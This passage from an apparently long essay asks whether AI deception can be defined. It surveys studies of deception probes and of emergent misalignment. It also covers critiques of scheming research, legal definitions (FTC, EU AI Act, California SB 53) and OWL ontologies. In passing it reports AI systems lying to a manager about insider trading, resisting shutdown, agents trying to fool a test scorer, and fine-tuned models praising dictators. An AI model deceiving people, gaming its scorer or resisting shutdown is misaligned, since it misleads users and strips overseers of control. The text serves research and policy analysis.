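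| Natarajan and colleagues | Instructed deception | Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 |

The last score is worse than guessing: the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. In one case, the prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to protect the company's reputation. The model still answered truthfully about the 737 MAX's software problems, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when a model doesn't say what its role calls for. Such a probe would flag many lies without detecting deception as such.

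They then trained probes on 16 more specific instructions, such as to bluff or to tell a white lie. The best single probe they tried averaged 0.721, but picking the best specific probe for each set of answers raised the average to 0.797. Picking the best of 16 would raise the average somewhat by luck alone, so they picked the best probe on half of each set and tested all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with the 6.25% expected by luck, so the sorts of deception do seem to differ. But the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores to the same answers, so these sorts overlap.

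Luikham's results are similarly mixed. The probe he trained on instructed deception usually detected uninstructed deception. But when he trained one to sort answers into fabrications, omissions and honest answers, it correctly identified only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

Poor transfer doesn't prove that there are separate causes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists four possible reasons for it:

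- the model represents deception in a single way, but other things easily mask it;
- the model represents deception in several ways, and the probe picks up only some of them;
- the probe detects something that merely tends to accompany deception;
- the training examples were too narrow.

Only the second of these is evidence against a common cause. The same paper reports, however, that different types of deception became more separate inside models as model size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Experiments on small models may therefore make deception look more unified than it is in the most capable models.

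Good transfer doesn't prove a common cause either, because a probe can detect something that has no effect. To test for causes, researchers have to intervene. Luikham calculated the average difference between a model's activations in deceptive and honest answers, once for instructed deception and once for uninstructed deception. Each difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. He then subtracted one direction or the other from the model's activations while it answered questions without an instruction to deceive. Of the answers that had been fabrications, 97% became honest with the direction from instructed deception and 86% with the one from uninstructed deception. Random directions changed 35%.

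This suggests that the two kinds of deception have partly the same cause. The angle between their directions was about 60°, where identical directions would be at 0° and unrelated ones at almost 90°. But the directions that worked best for changing the answers came from the end of the prompt, where a probe could find hardly any sign of uninstructed deception. So a company could find a reliable detector without finding the cause. Luikham, an independent researcher working alone, also tested only one model, and only a few of its uninstructed answers were fabrications.

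### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence of a common cause comes from work on misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or gave dangerous advice when users asked about things unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, puts the rate of such answers at 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

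Several teams have looked for a mechanism. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in models given different narrow training. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such models also use the same components. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head being in all three top fives would be less than one in a thousand.

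Some overlap was likely because Haseeb and Tahir calculated the direction of misalignment in all three models from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Their next experiment is more convincing. They replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model, and compared this with replacing random heads. The table shows how many answers were misaligned.

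| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads clearly matter more than random ones, at least on the nine prompts in this test. Most of the misalignment in the medical model remained, though, so these heads aren't its only cause.

A popular explanation is that the training brings out a bad character that the model could already play. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the feature in GPT-4o's activations that was most effective at making the model misaligned. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening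 one of these features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The paper traces the features to stories on the web about villains and domination.

Nadaf goes further and claims that a small set of directions in a model's activations is "necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment". He ran the same answers through a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, and derived the directions from the differences in its activations. When he blocked them during training on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without that training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

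This claim is about what causes misalignment in one model, and it doesn't define misalignment. Other models might become misaligned in another way. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all, which weakens the first half of the claim, because a model that hadn't learned the advice wouldn't be expected to generalize from it. Nadaf's models also didn't reproduce Betley and colleagues' comparison. They gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

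### Rival explanations

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of why the misbehaviour spreads. The first is that the model treats the training data as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who keeps writing insecure code is probably malicious, so the model answers other questions as a malicious person would. The second is that the spread is a side effect. Training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes also affect other behaviour. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more misalignment when he divided it among four subjects. This fits the first explanation, since bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence about the speaker. But the strongest version of that explanation also predicted that moving the model along the persona directions would barely worsen its performance on its ordinary training data, and Nadaf found that this prediction was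 wrong.

Other researchers doubt explanations based on the character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes such explanations for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on questions before narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to the same questions would be afterwards. The pattern of misalignment therefore depends partly on the questions and on what the model was like before that training.

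It is also unclear to what extent these experiments measure the same thing. Usually, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and sufficiently coherent answers that score below 30 count as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and that a judge may mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. The paper replaces the single score with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and applies them to eight models and thirteen sets of training data. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways.

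Two models with the same overall rate therefore needn't have the same problem, though a common cause is still possible, since one disease can produce different symptoms in different patients. According to Domingues and colleagues, nobody can yet test the rival explanations against each other, because their supporters have used different models, data and training methods.

### Lessons from ape language

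Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming", which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird", and many people thought she had invented a name for it. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

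Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming, which often rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe the results as if models had human motives. In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and it did. This may only show that the model follows instructions. Other studies commonly give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing itself to be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model's choices are just as inconsistent, the original result was alarming because of the shutdown story, not because of how the model handled the conflict.

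They don't deny that AI systems could scheme, and they praise studies with good controls. They consider the objection that the danger is so great that we should accept weaker evidence, but answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how we judge whether something is happening. This seems right, and it doesn't rule out caution, since a developer can take precautions against something only 10% likely without claiming that it is certain.

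Their complaint about fictional stories is weaker since the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved real servers. Shkolnikov accepts that the break-in is strong evidence that such systems are capable and hard to control. He denies that it shows malicious or deceptive agency, because the test gave the agents their objective and the surrounding software kept them working on it.

### Do the tests measure what they are named after?

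What Summerfield and colleagues find missing is partly construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how well language-model benchmarks do on this. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that

- 78.2% defined what they were supposed to measure;
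- 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
- 53.4% of the benchmarks came with some evidence that they measured the right thing;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks for alignment often have contested definitions. Their own categories also left room for judgement. When two people separately reviewed each of 46 papers, their answers agreed only moderately well.

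A contested definition of deception doesn't settle whether a test works, because a test can be valid for one definition and not for another, as long as the paper states which one it means. Bean and colleagues recommend checking that a test's results agree with results from tests for similar things and differ from results from tests for other things. Both checks matter for the probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe recognised some kinds of deception that weren't in its training data, but probes of this type also tend to flag fiction, which deceives nobody.

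### What a common mechanism would prove

If researchers found one mechanism behind every kind of deception in every language model they tested, that would be a good reason to think that deception by language models is a natural kind. They could use the mechanism to predict when a model would mislead people, and could perhaps remove the mechanism.

The mechanism still might not be necessary for deception in general. Neither Pluribus nor people have attention heads, so a definition in terms of attention heads would exclude both. Researchers could describe the mechanism more abstractly, as a process that selects statements for their effect on what someone believes. The experiments would then show which language models have such a process. But functional and traditional definitions differ on whether deception requires one, and experiments on language models don't settle that.

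An internal mechanism might not be sufficient for deception either, because the same mechanism could be active when a model deceives a user and when it writes lines for a liar in a play. To define deception, we would have to add a condition about the audience, and we can't check that condition by measuring only what happens inside the model.

Looking for a mechanism also risks circularity, because researchers first need examples of deception, and they choose these using a definition. Luikham had a language model label the uninstructed answers. When he labelled 120 of them by hand as a check, his labels matched the model's on 85% of the judgements about fabrication and 82% of those about omission. If a probe trained on such labels flags a poker bluff, someone still has to decide whether that is deception or a false alarm. An experiment could help by showing that whatever stops a model from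 lying also stops it from bluffing. That would be a reason to group bluffs with lies when predicting behaviour, but it wouldn't show that a bluff wrongs anyone.

Deception could still have a definition even if fabrication and omission had separate causes inside the model. We can define "wound", for example, though a wound can come from anything that cuts or tears the skin. A regulator could define deception by its effect on users. A developer who wanted to remove fabrication and omission would have to deal with each cause separately, and might prefer to give them different names.

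## Definitions written for laws and formal ontologies

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines deception by its effect on users. It enforces a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", but no single ruling or document had definitively explained what "deceptive" meant. The FTC's chairman wanted Congress to define the word, while three commissioners thought this unnecessary. The FTC (1983) then reviewed the cases that it and the courts had decided, and set out the elements common to all of them.

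### The FTC's test for deception

There are three elements, all of them required:

- A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what they buy or how they use it.

The list leaves out several conditions that philosophers have argued over. People need only be likely to form a false belief, and the seller needn't have said anything false. A Listerine label put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC held that this implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. The label misled people in much the same way as Mary's answer about Valentino.

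Intent can serve as evidence, although it isn't on the list. If a seller intended an advertisement to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that a consumer who read it that way was reasonable. If a seller meant to imply a claim, the FTC infers that the claim was material. The seller's state of mind matters more directly for opinions, because the FTC can act against an opinion that the seller doesn't honestly hold.

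Applying the definition mostly requires judging what is "reasonable". A few people may think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio who sells it isn't deceiving them. However, a material claim is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most consumers read it differently.

The test gives the right answer about the shopkeeper whose truthful price sign leads a man who wrongly expects rain to buy an umbrella. Ward and colleagues' conditions counted this as deception about the weather, but a sign about prices isn't likely to mislead a reasonable person about the weather. The test doesn't cover GPT-4's report on its insider trade, because the reader was a fictional manager, not a consumer. If a car dealer used the model to write advertisements and it left out that a nearly new car had been a rental, the FTC could find the omission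 misleading without finding out whether the model had any aim of its own. The FTC has held that silence about a car's earlier use can mislead buyers when the price is close to that of a new one.

### What the EU counts as an AI system

The European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of an "AI system". The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. It is fairly clear how the guidelines apply to a digital thermostat with a fixed rule, although they don't discuss thermostats.

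| Element | Status | Digital thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Required | Yes |
| Has some independence from human control | Required | Yes |
| Learns after deployment | Optional | No |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Required | Yes, the set temperature |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Required | No |
| Produces outputs such as predictions or decisions | Required | Yes |
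| Can influence its surroundings through those outputs | Required | Yes |

The thermostat does not meet the definition because a person wrote its whole rule. A thermostat that used months of data to learn when a family comes home would probably qualify. One that averaged last week's temperatures to predict tomorrow's would not, because the Commission excludes very simple predictions even when they technically involve machine learning.

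Under the Commission's definition, a system can qualify whether or not it learns after deployment. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, make adaptation the test of agency. The two definitions don't conflict, because the Commission isn't trying to identify agents.

The European Commission calls inference an indispensable condition for an AI system, but it isn't always enough, even when a system meets the other conditions. The Commission accepts that some systems that speed up or approximate well-established methods can infer, yet its guidelines exclude them. It also treats many years of use as a sign that a system does only "basic data processing". A method's age may help a regulator leave familiar software alone, but it is hard to see how it could be part of what makes something an AI system.

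Game-playing programs raise a similar difficulty. Pluribus learned its strategy by playing against itself, so it should count as an AI system. The guidelines exclude a chess program that uses minimax (looking ahead on the assumption that each side will make its best move) if people wrote its rules for judging positions, on the grounds that it doesn't need to learn from data. But they include systems that reason from knowledge supplied by experts, which don't need to learn from data either, and they list "search" among the methods those systems use. A developer with a chess program could reasonably wonder which passage applies.

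The Commission says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation. Borderline cases also matter less than one might expect, because most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The Act's stricter rules depend on further conditions about risk.

### Laws against "deceptive techniques"

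One of those rules, the ban in Article 5 as adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if three further conditions hold. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

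Because an effect is enough, nobody has to show that the developer or the system aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" complicates this because it clearly applies to "manipulative" but, grammatically, may or may not apply to "deceptive". "Materially", "appreciably" and "significant" also require considerable judgement.

The Act probably doesn't cover Pluribus's bluffs. An opponent who folds a better hand wouldn't have folded if he had seen Pluribus's cards, but players agree to play without seeing each other's cards, and losing a pot isn't normally a significant harm. The case would be stronger against a gambling site that told its customers they were playing people, secretly ran Pluribus against them, and took their savings. The Act can therefore apply differently to the two cases whether or not a bluff is deception.

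California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses the same phrase for a different purpose. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), one kind of incident occurs when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques

- against its developer,
- to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring,
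- outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and
- in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

All four conditions are required. Unlike the other kinds of incident on the list, this one doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. The law separately defines "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The law defines twelve terms, including "property", but not "deceptive techniques".

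GPT-4's denial of insider trading wouldn't count as an incident, because GPT-4 made it to a manager rather than the developer, and nothing about it suggested a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. METR found that some of the agents had looked for ways to fool the test's scorer. Someone applying the clause would have to decide whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, whether a test of hacking is "designed to elicit" deception, and how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk. People who agreed on a philosophical definition of deception could still disagree about all three.

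The clause also appears in the state's Labor Code, in provisions on employees who report dangers. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that this version refers to a "foundation model", a broader class that includes models trained with less computing power. The same behaviour by a smaller model can therefore meet the Labor Code version but not the other. The legislature presumably had different purposes for the two versions, since hearing from a worried employee is less of a burden on the state than requiring every developer to file reports.

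### "An A is a B that Cs"

Lawyers can leave a phrase undefined because a judge will eventually interpret it, but a computer needs more explicit instructions. In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. Researchers use ontologies to combine data from different sources, such as hospitals that describe the same infection in different words.

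Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) supplies the most general categories, on which others build ontologies for particular fields. In *Introduction to the Logic of Definitions*, Barry Smith (2013), one of BFO's developers, recommends Aristotelian definitions of the form "an A is a B that Cs". B is the term directly above A in the ontology, and C is what distinguishes As from other Bs. For example, a cell is an anatomical structure that consists of cytoplasm surrounded by a plasma membrane.

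The conditions in a definition should be necessary and jointly sufficient, but Smith adds that this isn't enough. "A perpetual motion machine is a prime number divisible by 4" has no counterexamples, because there are no perpetual motion machines and no such primes. He therefore also requires that something meet the conditions, and that the conditions use simpler terms than the one being defined.

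Definitions in the Aristotelian form can still be circular, although Smith claims that the form automatically prevents this. The chain of Bs only leads upwards, but C can contain a term whose own definition mentions A. Smith's definition of a cell mentions the plasma membrane, and his next example defines a plasma membrane as a "cell part" that surrounds the cytoplasm. Seppälä, Ruttenberg and Smith (2017), in *Guidelines for writing definitions in ontologies*, criticise a similar pair from a real ontology, which defines a training process as achieving a training objective and a training objective as being fulfilled by some training.

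They also advise authors to remove anything that isn't a defining condition, along with lists of examples that begin with "such as". Following this advice would remove the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness" and the examples of outputs from the EU's definition of an AI system. California's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" has neither, but is otherwise very similar to the EU's.

A definition can have the Aristotelian form without stating an essence. In *Definitions in Ontologies* (2016), Seppälä, Ruttenberg and colleagues distinguish universals, which are types of things in the world, from "defined classes", which people mark out by more or less arbitrary criteria. One of their examples of a defined class is a building located in the city of Buffalo. Like the definition of a cell, this has a B (building) and a C (located in Buffalo), but being in Buffalo isn't what makes a building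 the kind of thing it is.

### What a computer can infer about a deceptive act

Many ontologies use the Web Ontology Language, OWL, which lets a program called a reasoner draw conclusions from definitions and data. Here is a simplified version of the traditional definition of deception, written as necessary conditions only:

```
Class: DeceptiveAct
  SubClassOf: Act
    and (causes some FalseBelief)
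    and (motivated_by some IntentionToMislead)
```

In the ontology language OWL, a SubClassOf axiom can state that every deceptive act meets certain conditions, but not that every act which meets them is deceptive. Replacing SubClassOf with EquivalentTo makes the conditions sufficient as well as necessary. Ontogenesis' *Defining Definitions* (2010) notes that people who work with OWL often reserve the word "definition" for conditions that are both.

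The table shows what a reasoner could conclude about an act from different records.

| What the data record | With SubClassOf | With EquivalentTo |
|---|---|---|
| The act was deceptive | It caused a false belief, and an intention to mislead motivated it | The same |
| It caused a false belief, and an intention to mislead motivated it | Nothing about whether it was deceptive | It was deceptive |
| It caused a false belief; the data don't mention intention | Nothing about whether it was deceptive | Nothing about whether it was deceptive |
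| It caused a false belief, and no intention to mislead motivated it | It wasn't deceptive | It wasn't deceptive |

The third row is the usual situation with language models. OWL makes the open-world assumption, so it treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. The reasoner therefore can't conclude that GPT-4's report was deceptive, or that it wasn't. Many databases instead treat missing facts as false. A program that did this with intentions would classify the report as not deceptive, and probably almost every other act by an AI system too.

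In the last row, the necessary conditions are enough to rule the act out as deceptive. They also let the reasoner detect contradictions in the data, such as the one that would arise if someone had labelled that act deceptive.

The first row is riskier. If a researcher labels GPT-4's report a DeceptiveAct because its reader would have been misled, the reasoner will infer that an intention to mislead motivated the report, although nobody has found one. Yudkowsky warned about this mistake, but here the computer makes the inference automatically, and someone who reads the database later may mistake the inferred intention for a finding.

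A regulator could use a functional definition, in which an act is deceptive if and only if it causes a false belief and benefits whoever performs it. The reasoner could then classify the report without data on intention. But giving both definitions to the same class would be a mistake. If a deceptive act is equivalent to each set of conditions, the two sets are equivalent to each other, and the reasoner will infer that every act that causes a false belief and benefits whoever performs it involves an intention to mislead. If the data listed a moth's camouflage as such an act, the reasoner would infer that the moth intended to mislead birds. Seppälä and colleagues recommend a single definition for each class. People who want both definitions can use two classes with different names.

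### Sowa on terms that depend on each other

The reasoner's only information about intentions is what people enter, which is a reason to define "intention" as well. But the chain of definitions has to stop somewhere, as the computer scientist John Sowa explains in *Agents*. He defines an agent as an animate entity that can do something on purpose, but in his ontology a purpose is an intention of some agent, so the definition is circular.

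Sowa thinks that such circles are inevitable for the basic terms of any theory. His example is Newton's equation F = ma, where F is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. We can use the equation to define mass from force or force from mass, but not both. If every force and every mass in the universe were doubled, the equation would still be true. Newton assumed that acceleration, at least, could be defined separately, in terms of distance and time. But in Einstein's theory, mass affects the structure of space and time, so even that definition depends on mass. Sowa concludes that laws or axioms can define basic terms only implicitly, by describing how the terms are related.

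This doesn't rule out necessary and sufficient conditions, because Lewis's method can turn a set of axioms into explicit definitions if exactly one set of things fits them. "Agent" also may not be basic in Sowa's sense. Sowa suggests that we could break the circle by finding which features of living things let them act as agents. He starts with Aristotle's list of the functions of living things: nutrition, perception, desire, movement, imagery and thought. For a robot, nutrition would be recharging its batteries, and for a program it would be getting computer time. Sowa expects that a formal version would require axioms for all the most general concepts in the ontology, which could take generations.

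A quicker solution, used by people who build ontologies, is to leave some terms undefined. Smith points out that the highest term in an ontology has no broader term above it. The ontology's author can either borrow a broader term from a more general ontology or declare the highest term primitive, as with "entity", which is too general to define without circularity. Primitive terms are explained with examples, advice on usage and axioms. The Gene Ontology's *Guidelines for logical definitions* likewise exclude its top-level classes from having equivalence conditions.

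A term can be primitive in one ontology and defined in another. Someone who wants to classify incidents involving AI systems could leave "intention" primitive and let psychologists or philosophers define it elsewhere. The reasoner would still apply the definition of a deceptive act correctly, but people would have to decide which acts had an intention behind them. If they disagreed about this for language models, they would record the same acts differently, even though they all used the same definition. The FTC's test similarly leaves people to judge what is "reasonable", since the policy statement illustrates the word with many cases but gives no formula for it.

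### What success in use shows

BFO has been widely adopted. Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg (2021), in *Basic Formal Ontology*, report that more than 350 projects were using its 38 classes, and Jansen and Smith (2025), in *Categories in Top-Level Ontologies*, note that it has become an ISO standard. The FTC (2016) restated its 1983 test with the same elements.

This is good evidence that people can apply these rules and coordinate their work with them, but weaker evidence about definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions. Seppälä and colleagues report that in many OWL ontologies most of the conditions are only necessary, because authors found sufficient ones difficult or impractical to state. These authors consider complete definitions the ideal, and their software is more useful when they write them. An ontology can therefore be useful without many sufficient conditions, though the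 difficulty of stating them doesn't show that they don't exist.

We also can't learn much about agency or deception in particular from BFO's success, because BFO deliberately excludes terms that belong to a single field such as psychology. The number of projects using BFO shows how widely it has been adopted, but not whether its categories match real divisions in nature. A class that let researchers predict facts they hadn't put into its definition would be better evidence of that. For example, the class "white blood cell" lets biologists predict a great deal about its members, unlike "building in Buffalo", which mostly lets us predict the weather at the building.

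California's definition of a "frontier model" gives a usable rule without identifying an essential property of such models. A foundation model qualifies if its training, including any later fine-tuning, takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model at first and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model qualifies. The condition is exact, necessary and sufficient, even though a model does not change in any important way when its training passes the threshold.

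The legislature evidently knew this. According to AGORA, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definition so that it still applies to models at the frontier of AI development. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. These considerations resemble Carnap's tests for an explication, with ease of enforcement in place of fruitfulness, and none of them concerns what a frontier model really is. A developer could avoid the rules by training an almost identical model with 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations. If many did so, the state would have a reason to lower the number or add another condition.
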